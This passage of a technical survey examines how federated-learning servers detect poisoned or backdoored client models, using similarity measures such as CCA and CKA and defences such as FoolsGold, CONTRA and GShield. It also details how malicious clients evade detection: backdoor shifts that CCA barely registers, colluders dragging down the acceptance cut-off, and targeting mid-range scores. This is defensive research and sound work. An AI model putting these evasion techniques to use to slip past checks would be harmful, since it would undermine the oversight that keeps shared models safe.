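where $v$ is a fixed direction and $s(x)$ is zero for ordinary images and positive for images with the trigger. On clean probes the two activation matrices are identical, so every measure gives a perfect score, subtraction and disagreement included. On a triggered image, the score of class $c$ rises by $s(x)\langle v, o_c\rangle$, where $o_c$ holds that class's output weights. If this inner product is 1 for the attacker's target class and 0 for the others, then $s(x) = 5$ adds 5 to the target's score and overturns any smaller lead.

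Training may not produce such a clean separation. FeRA found traces of backdoors using only 64 ordinary images, so clean probes can provide evidence of a backdoor. The derivation shows only that such evidence isn't guaranteed.

Ding and colleagues tested how well activations on ordinary inputs predict behaviour elsewhere. In each group of models, they took the most accurate as the reference and computed every other model's distance from it by each measure. They then checked whether more distant models also differed more from the reference in accuracy. A rank correlation of 1 means that the models fall in the same order by distance as by difference in accuracy, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. In the first two rows of the table, accuracy is that of a simple classifier trained on the activations to recognise sentiment. In the other rows, it is the model's own accuracy on inputs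 unlike those used to compute the distances.

| How the models differ | Accuracy on | PWCCA | Linear CKA | Procrustes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random seed and layer | Sentiment | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Random seed and deleted directions | Sentiment | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Fine-tuning seed | HANS, misleading word overlap | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
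| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Random seed, image networks | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | – | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The HANS result is the most encouraging one for CCA. It comes from 100 language models that performed similarly on ordinary sentences but scored anywhere from 0 to nearly 60% on sentence pairs designed to trick them. PWCCA tracked these hidden differences better than CKA did, and the gap was statistically significant at most layers. But on the last three rows no measure was much use. (PWCCA is missing for the image networks because they had more neurons than there were inputs.)

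None of these models was poisoned or trained to look normal on clean inputs. Their differences came from random seeds. Ding and colleagues suggest testing interpretability tools on models with built-in backdoors, but did not run such a test.

### What a wider probe set would reveal

Suppose the server does get some triggered images into its probe set. Plain CCA may still barely react. Let $s$ be the list of shifts for the $n$ probes, zero for the clean ones. The client's activation matrix is then

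$$X_k = X + s\,v^\top$$

For any vector $a$ perpendicular to $v$, the second term vanishes and $X_k a = X a$. With $p$ neurons, these vectors fill $p - 1$ dimensions, so as long as both matrices have full rank, the two subspaces share at least $p - 1$ dimensions and at least $p - 1$ of the canonical correlations are exactly 1. Hence

$$\bar\rho \ge \frac{p-1}{p}$$

If a backdoor shifts activations in only one direction, mean CCA cannot drop below 0.984 with 64 neurons or 0.998 with 512, even if half of the probes carry the trigger and the shift is very large. Honest clients will usually differ by more than that. A backdoor that shifts activations in several directions would lower the score further. Keeping only a few directions, or weighting them by activity, could also lower it.

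Linear CKA behaves very differently. Davari and colleagues derived what happens when one part of the inputs moves away from the rest in a fixed direction. As the distance grows, CKA between the old and new activations approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{d}$$

In this formula, $\rho$ is the share of probes that moved, $\mu$ is their average activation before the move, and $\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2$ is the average squared length of all the centred activations. The effective dimension $d$ is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and $p$ if it is spread evenly. With 5% of the probes moved, a middle fraction of 0.5 and $d = 9$, CKA falls to about 0.08 while mean CCA stays above 0.98.

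This sensitivity would help a defender, but a backdoor may need only a small shift, and a small shift hardly changes CKA either. *AttnDiff* (2026), which uses CKA to trace the origins of language models, gives a bound of $2\varepsilon^2$ on the drop in CKA when the table of similarities between inputs changes by a relative amount $\varepsilon$. A 10% change therefore lowers CKA by at most 0.02.

The server also has to find suitable probes without knowing the trigger. *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes* (2021) tested two ways of altering training images before computing CKA. Blending pairs of images made CKA more informative, while adding very faint pixel noise made it less informative, especially for networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly. The study did not involve backdoors, and neither alteration resembles a trigger such as a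 patch in the corner of an image.

Larger probe sets also require more computation. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), most versions of CKA needed about 10,000 ImageNet images to give stable results. Running that many CIFAR-10 images through ResNet20 would take about 410 billion multiplications per client, roughly ten times the computation a client uses for its own training in Lee and colleagues' setup.

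### Low scores for harmless changes

CKA can also fall sharply when a network's behaviour hasn't changed. Davari and colleagues took the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network and moved the activations of one whole class further from the others, without crossing the boundaries that separate the classes. CKA with the original activations fell towards zero, yet the same linear classifier still classified both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving the activations of a single image out of 10,000 had the same effect, though they had to move much further.

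Csiszárik and colleagues got a similar result by stitching a network to itself. They inserted a linear layer in the middle of the network, which initially left its input unchanged, and trained it to lower CKA while preserving the network's performance. CKA fell below 0.7 and accuracy stayed essentially the same. For comparison, successfully stitched pairs of separately trained ResNets had an average CKA of 0.92.

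The Procrustes distance and subtraction would also respond to these harmless changes, but CCA would barely change. Moving one class in a fixed direction is another change of the form $s\,v^\top$, so mean CCA would stay above $(p-1)/p$. In the self-stitching experiment, mean CCA would stay at 1 as long as the linear layer remained invertible. The high scores would be correct in both cases, but the same insensitivity makes CCA miss harmful changes of the same kind.

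Davari and colleagues then trained networks towards chosen CKA values while keeping their outputs the same. One network's accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.4% when they maximised the CKA between its first and last layers, which normally differ a great deal, and by the same amount when they minimised the CKA between all its layers. They compared layers within one network rather than two clients, so they did not demonstrate an attack on a server. They urge particular caution where the procedure that produced a model is unknown or uncontrolled, as it is for a federated server.

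*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that training language models to have low CKA with each other left their outputs very similar. It concludes that functional differences have to be measured in the outputs.

### Testing behaviour directly

Stitching tests more than whether predictions match. A server could attach a client's early layers to the global model's later layers and check whether the combined model still works. It should not train a translating layer between them, because that layer would undo the rescaling and reordering that the test is meant to detect.

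Even if two networks work well when stitched together, they may rely on different features. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) describes two ResNet-18 networks, one trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and the other on copies in which a coloured pixel indicated the class. The second network learned to rely on the pixel and did only slightly better than chance on ordinary images. When the researchers stitched its early layers to the ordinary network's later ones, using images with the pixel, the standard tests still rated the two networks as highly similar in the deep layers.

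Their remedy checks which differences between images a network ignores:

1. Start from random noise and adjust it until the first network's activations nearly match those for a real training image. Repeat this for every training image.
2. Train the translating layer on these artificial images, so that the stitched network imitates the second network's response to them.
3. Measure on normal test images how well the stitched network agrees with the second network.

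If both networks rely on the same cues, they respond to the artificial images as they do to the originals, and the translation still works. Otherwise, the second network responds to the artificial images differently. Agreement quickly fell to chance level with the pixel-reading network but was much higher between networks that differed only in their random seed.

This is closer to what a backdoor defence needs, since a backdoored model also responds to a cue that honest models ignore. But the pixel-reading network relied almost entirely on its cue, whereas a backdoored model uses ordinary features until the trigger appears. Athanasiadis and colleagues considered only image classifiers and did not test backdoors or federated clients. They acknowledge that there is no ground truth for functional similarity to check the method against. A server would also have to generate a new set of artificial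 images for every client in every round.

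## When a malicious client can pass as an honest one

Honest clients' similarity scores vary, so the server has to accept a range of scores to keep those clients. A malicious client passes if its score falls within that range, even if its harmful change affects the score somewhat.

### The width of the benign spread

Suppose the server rejects any client that scores more than two standard deviations below the honest mean. If honest clients average 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the cut-off is 0.86. If they average 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.10, as they might when their data differs a lot, the cut-off is 0.55. A malicious client that scores 0.60 is rejected in the first case, at 15 standard deviations below the mean, but passes in the second, at 1.5 below.

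The second server can't raise its cut-off without rejecting many more honest clients. If honest scores follow a normal distribution, a cut-off of 0.55 already rejects about 2% of honest clients, and raising it would reject 31% at 0.70 and 86% at 0.86. With a small probe set, even a network unrelated to the reference can pass a cut-off of 0.55.

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues includes MinMax, an attack that depends directly on the benign spread, measured as distance between updates. MinMax keeps each malicious update no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. On MNIST, accuracy under MinMax averaged 91.4% across the defences with IID data and 35.2% with non-IID data. Without an attack, the same change in the data lowered accuracy only from 98.5% to 91.4%. The effect was much weaker on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under MinMax fell from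 73.9% to 71.7%.

### What the attacker knows and influences

An attacker can imitate an honest client more easily if it knows how the server measures similarity. In *Can We Trust the Similarity Measurement in Federated Learning?*, Wang, Hu and Zou (2023) found that poisoned models can pass checks based on the length, distance or cosine similarity of parameters while differing greatly from honest models.

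The choice of reference affects how accurately a client can estimate its own CCA score. If the reference is the global model, every client already has a copy and can estimate its score using inputs similar to the server's. The estimate is less reliable if the server trains its own reference and keeps the probe set secret. Neither measure helps against changes to the model that leave the score the same on any probe set, such as changes to the output layer.

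Attackers can also lower the cut-off the server uses to judge them. Suppose the cut-off is two standard deviations below the mean score. Eight honest clients have a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.02, and two malicious clients both score 0.70. The honest scores alone would give a cut-off of 0.86. But the server doesn't know which clients are honest, and if it uses all ten scores, the mean falls to 0.86 and the standard deviation rises to 0.082. The cut-off is then 0.696, so both malicious clients pass. Using the median and a robust measure of spread reduces this problem as long as most clients are honest.

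When the reference is made up of other clients, coordinated clients can influence it in the same way. In the earlier example, three colluders with identical models had a higher average similarity than the honest clients. A group can also divide the harm among its members, as in the distributed backdoor attack, so that no single client stands out.

### How far passing clients can move the model

Suppose $m$ of the $n$ clients in a round are malicious and all of them pass. If the server gives every client equal weight, the malicious clients' total weight $a_M$ is $m/n$. With each update shortened to a length of at most $L$, the earlier bound of $2\,a_M L$ on the distance between the server's aggregate $g$ and the honest average $g_H$ becomes

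$$\lVert g - g_H \rVert \le \frac{2mL}{n}$$

If 2 of 20 clients are malicious, they can move the aggregate by at most $0.2L$. A plain average of shortened updates has the same bound, so the guarantee comes entirely from limiting the length of the updates.

A score that compares the updates themselves would restrict passing clients more than CCA does. If a malicious update and the honest average both have length $L$, and their cosine similarity is at least the cut-off $\tau$, the distance between them is at most $L\sqrt{2 - 2\tau}$. This limit is $0.53L$ with a cut-off of 0.86 and $0.95L$ with a cut-off of 0.55, compared with $2L$ without a cut-off. CCA doesn't bound this distance, because two models can have identical activations in one layer and very different parameters elsewhere.

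Small effects can add up over many rounds. Suppose malicious clients push the model a distance $\delta$ in the same direction every round, while honest training undoes a fraction $c$ of the displacement so far. The displacement $d_t$ then follows

$$d_{t+1} = (1-c)\,d_t + \delta$$

and settles at $\delta/c$. With $\delta = 0.2L$ and $c = 0.1$, it settles at $2L$, ten times the limit for one round. If honest training doesn't correct the change at all, $c$ is 0 and the displacement keeps growing. A backdoor may come close to this case, since honest clients have no images with the trigger and so little reason to unlearn it.

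### Evidence from 2,040 settings

Zhang and colleagues tested every combination of 15 attacks, 17 defences, two datasets, two training algorithms, and IID or non-IID data (alpha 0.5). They trained LeNet-5, a small network, on MNIST, and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Every client took part in every round. None of the 17 defences uses CCA or CKA, so the results show only how hard it is to stop malicious clients in general.

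The table gives the accuracy, averaged over eight model poisoning attacks, of five of these defences and a plain mean. Clients took several training steps per round, as in FedAvg. FLAME clusters updates by cosine similarity, shortens the ones it keeps and adds noise.

| Defence | MNIST, IID | MNIST, non-IID | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain mean | 75.1% | 56.5% | 63.5% | 56.8% |
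| Krum | 72.0% | 45.8% | 73.7% | 57.5% |
| Median | 85.9% | 59.7% | 71.7% | 71.0% |
| FLAME | 85.9% | 70.9% | 75.3% | 68.0% |
| DnC | 97.6% | 74.5% | 76.5% | 75.4% |
| FLTrust | 93.3% | 90.8% | 72.7% | 70.8% |

On MNIST, only FLTrust stayed above 90% with non-IID data, and it had trusted data from the same distribution as the clients' data. On CIFAR-10, the median and DnC lost about one point, but when clients sent an update after every training step, DnC fell from 75.2% to 52.3% and the median from 71.4% to 61.0%.

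The other seven attacks used poisoned data, mostly to plant backdoors. On MNIST with several local steps, their average success rate rose from 6.3% with IID data to 40.3% with non-IID data under FLAME, but fell from 21.0% to 13.8% under FLTrust. Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for non-IID data.

The benchmark also suggests that malicious clients do less damage when they closely imitate honest ones. In the Mimic attack, malicious clients copy one honest client's update, so any score computed from one update at a time is the same for the copy and the original. The attack shifts influence from the other clients to the copied one. Averaged over all defences and settings, Mimic lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 93.7% on MNIST and from 71.2% to 65.5% on CIFAR-10, while random noise lowered it to 66.5% and 50.3%. A server could detect exact copies by comparing clients'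 updates, since honest clients are unlikely to send identical ones.

### Treating high similarity as suspicious

FoolsGold, introduced in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018), targets sybils, which are multiple clients controlled by one attacker. Sybils share a goal, so they tend to push the model in the same direction round after round, while honest clients with different data push in more varied directions. The server adds up each client's past updates, compares the totals by cosine similarity and gives less weight to clients whose totals closely resemble another client's. The paper reports that this works even when sybils outnumber honest clients, and that the server doesn't need to know how many sybils there are.

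*CONTRA*, by Awan, Luo and Li, builds on this idea. For each client, the server averages the few highest cosine similarities between that client's accumulated updates and those of other clients. A high average reduces the client's weight and its reputation, which affects how likely the server is to select that client in later rounds.

Awan and colleagues tested both methods against label flipping. They used 100 clients for the image datasets and 50 for a dataset of loan records, and sampled a tenth of the clients each round. The table shows averages over various levels of skew and proportions of malicious clients between 5% and 50%. Each cell for the two defences gives the accuracy followed by the attack success rate.

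| Dataset | Accuracy without an attack | FoolsGold | CONTRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 90% | 77.41% / 2.66% | 82.15% / 0.87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 73.85% / 2.94% | 78.03% / 0.82% |
| Loan | 85% | 77.75% / 4.04% | 82.30% / 1.00% |

Both defences almost eliminated the targeted error but also lost accuracy. Awan and colleagues attribute FoolsGold's loss to its mistaking honest clients with similar data for sybils. The figures don't establish this, because FoolsGold's accuracy on MNIST was usually lowest with the strongest skew, where honest clients should resemble one another least. Skewed data also lowers accuracy by itself, and the study gives only one attack-free accuracy per dataset, so readers can't tell how much of the loss FoolsGold caused.

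CONTRA does worse against a single attacker because it detects malicious clients by how closely their updates resemble each other. On nearly IID MNIST data, reducing the number of malicious clients from 20 to one lowered accuracy from 85.22% to 81.23% and raised the attack success rate from 1.9% to 8.43%. Combining CONTRA with Multi-Krum, which rejects outliers, restored accuracy to 84.88% and lowered the attack success rate to 2.7%. Awan and colleagues also acknowledge that coordinated clients could disguise their similarity without losing their combined effect, and leave this to future work.

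FoolsGold did far worse in the broader benchmark. Zhang and colleagues tested it against the seven data poisoning attacks on MNIST and measured an average attack success rate of 47.9% and an accuracy of 49.9%, compared with 76.7% and 89.6% for a plain mean. With several local steps per round, the attack success rate fell from 76.0% on IID data to 35.5% on non-IID data, which fits the assumption that honest clients differ. But accuracy also fell, from 42.6% to 24.8%, so some of the apparent protection may come from the model failing.

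### Learning the honest range from early rounds

Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, estimate the benign spread before the server starts looking for attackers:

1. During the first 5, 10 or 15 rounds, the server computes cosine similarities between clients' last-layer gradients and splits the clients into two clusters.
2. It keeps the larger, denser cluster and records the mean and standard deviation of its similarity scores.
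3. After this period, it accepts only clients whose scores are within a set number of standard deviations of that mean.

The third step also excludes clients with unusually high scores. The server has already fixed the accepted range, so later attackers can't widen it as attackers did in the ten-client example. But GShield assumes that the early rounds contain no attackers. It doesn't keep a separate history for each client, so a client gains no extra trust by behaving well.

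The tests used label flipping, 50 clients and an alpha of 0.5. Sameera K. M. and colleagues measured the share of examples from the attacked class that the model still classified correctly. On CIC-Darknet2020, a network traffic dataset, with 25% malicious clients and five safe rounds, this share was 76.8% for GShield and below 0.3% for Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and FLAME. The gap was much smaller on Fashion-MNIST, where GShield reached 92.3% and the next-best method 88.8%. The abstract's "43% to 65%" improvement matches GShield's lead in percentage points over FLAME and the trimmed mean in one CIC-Darknet2020 setting.

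A longer safe period did not always help. On CIC-Darknet2020 with 25% malicious clients, GShield's result fell from 76.8% with five safe rounds to 62.3% with 15. The initial clustering may also make the accepted range too narrow. It always splits the clients into two groups, even when all of them are honest, so clients with unusual data may have no influence on the range the server later uses to decide whether to accept them.

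### Trusted data or a substitute

*H+* (Zuo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compares short, randomly chosen sections of each update with the same sections of a reference update. The server keeps the most similar clients, repeats the comparison with other sections, and averages only the updates from clients it kept every time. It also penalises updates of unusual magnitude. The random choice makes it harder for an attacker to predict which parameters the server will check.

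The reference can come from clean data on the server or from clients that the server knows to be honest. With clean data, 50 clients and fairly mild skew, H+ reached 66% to 67% accuracy on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack, when half the clients were malicious. When 90% were malicious, it reached 50% to 56%, compared with 36% to 46% for FLTrust.

When the server has no trusted data, H+ takes its reference from an existing robust rule, such as Krum. The choice of rule can decide whether the defence works. On CIFAR-100 with strong skew and 40% malicious clients, accuracy under one attack was 53.3% when the reference came from Krum and 14.4% when it came from the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates).

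Zuo and colleagues write that H+ can't exceed the limits of the rule that supplies its reference. Their results are slightly more encouraging. Krum alone reached only 5.7% accuracy in that test, so a rule can evidently be good enough to identify honest clients even when it is too inaccurate to train the model.

These accuracies are the highest each run reached, so a model that collapsed later would still look good. The server also needs a rough idea of how many clients are honest to decide how many to keep, though in one set of tests a moderate change in this number altered accuracy by at most about four points.

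### Clustering around known honest clients

A fixed cut-off or a fixed number of clusters works poorly when malicious clients attack only in some rounds. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses clustering that adapts to each round. For this to work, the server must have at least two clients known to be honest.

EnCAgg first reduces the gradients to the two directions in which they vary most. It uses the distance between two known honest clients to decide how close together gradients must be to belong to the same cluster. The number of clusters can vary, and the known clients help the server identify the honest cluster even if most clients are malicious. A small generator network then adds artificial points around the edge of this cluster, so that some honest outliers may join it through these points when the server clusters again. Finally, the server discards the artificial points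 and averages the real gradients in the cluster.

On CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, EnCAgg reached 81.6% accuracy without an attack. With up to 60% malicious clients, it reached 80.4% to 81.5% under three attacks. FLTrust reached 79.4% under one of them but only about 20% under the other two. (In these tests each malicious client decided separately in each round whether to attack, so the share of poisoned gradients was often below 60%.)

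EnCAgg also performed well against an attacker that knew the aggregation rule and the honest clients' gradients. Accuracy was 97.5% with 10% malicious clients and 94.7% with 60%, apparently on MNIST. However, the paper's list of settings doesn't show how skewed the clients' data was, so it is unclear whether the honest clients' gradients varied widely. If the two known clients have similar data, the permitted distance will be small and EnCAgg may exclude honest clients with rare classes. The artificial points are meant to recover such clients, but in a news recommendation test, removing the generator lowered performance by only about 0.1 points.

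### Rewarding similarity and punishing it

CCA weighting gives more weight to clients that resemble others, whereas FoolsGold and CONTRA give them less. In the example below, each client's score $s$ is its highest similarity to any other client. One rule sets weights in proportion to $s$, and the other in proportion to $1 - s$.

| Client | Score | Weight when the server rewards similarity | Weight when it punishes similarity |
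| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two honest clients with nearly the same data, each | 0.98 | 16.9% | 1.7% |
| Honest client with ordinary data | 0.85 | 14.7% | 12.4% |
| Honest client with rare classes | 0.60 | 10.4% | 33.1% |
| Two colluding clients, each | 0.99 | 17.1% | 0.8% |
| Lone attacker | 0.40 | 6.9% | 49.6% |

Rewarding similarity gives more weight to the colluders and less to the client with rare classes. Penalising similarity removes almost all the colluders' weight, but does the same to the two honest clients with similar data, which could be neighbouring hospitals with similar patients. The lone attacker then gets nearly half the total weight. If the server multiplied the two kinds of weight, the honest pair would still lose most of its influence.

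A server can instead reject scores at both extremes, as GShield does, or check separately for changes that are too small and changes that are too large, as FeRA does. If the server in the example accepted only scores from 0.50 to 0.97, it would exclude all three malicious clients, but also the honest pair. An attacker would then aim for a score in the middle of that range.

The two rules conflict less if they use different references. The server could reward similarity to a model trained on trusted data and separately limit the combined weight of clients that are nearly identical. If each such group got the weight of one client, the honest pair would keep half its normal influence instead of almost none. The weight of the client with rare classes would still depend on whether the trusted data included those classes.

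An upper limit on CCA scores may be hard to set. All clients start a round from the same model, so after brief training even honest clients may have canonical correlations close to 1 with one another. If an honest pair scores 0.98 and a colluding pair scores 0.99, the gap could be smaller than the ordinary variation between probe sets.
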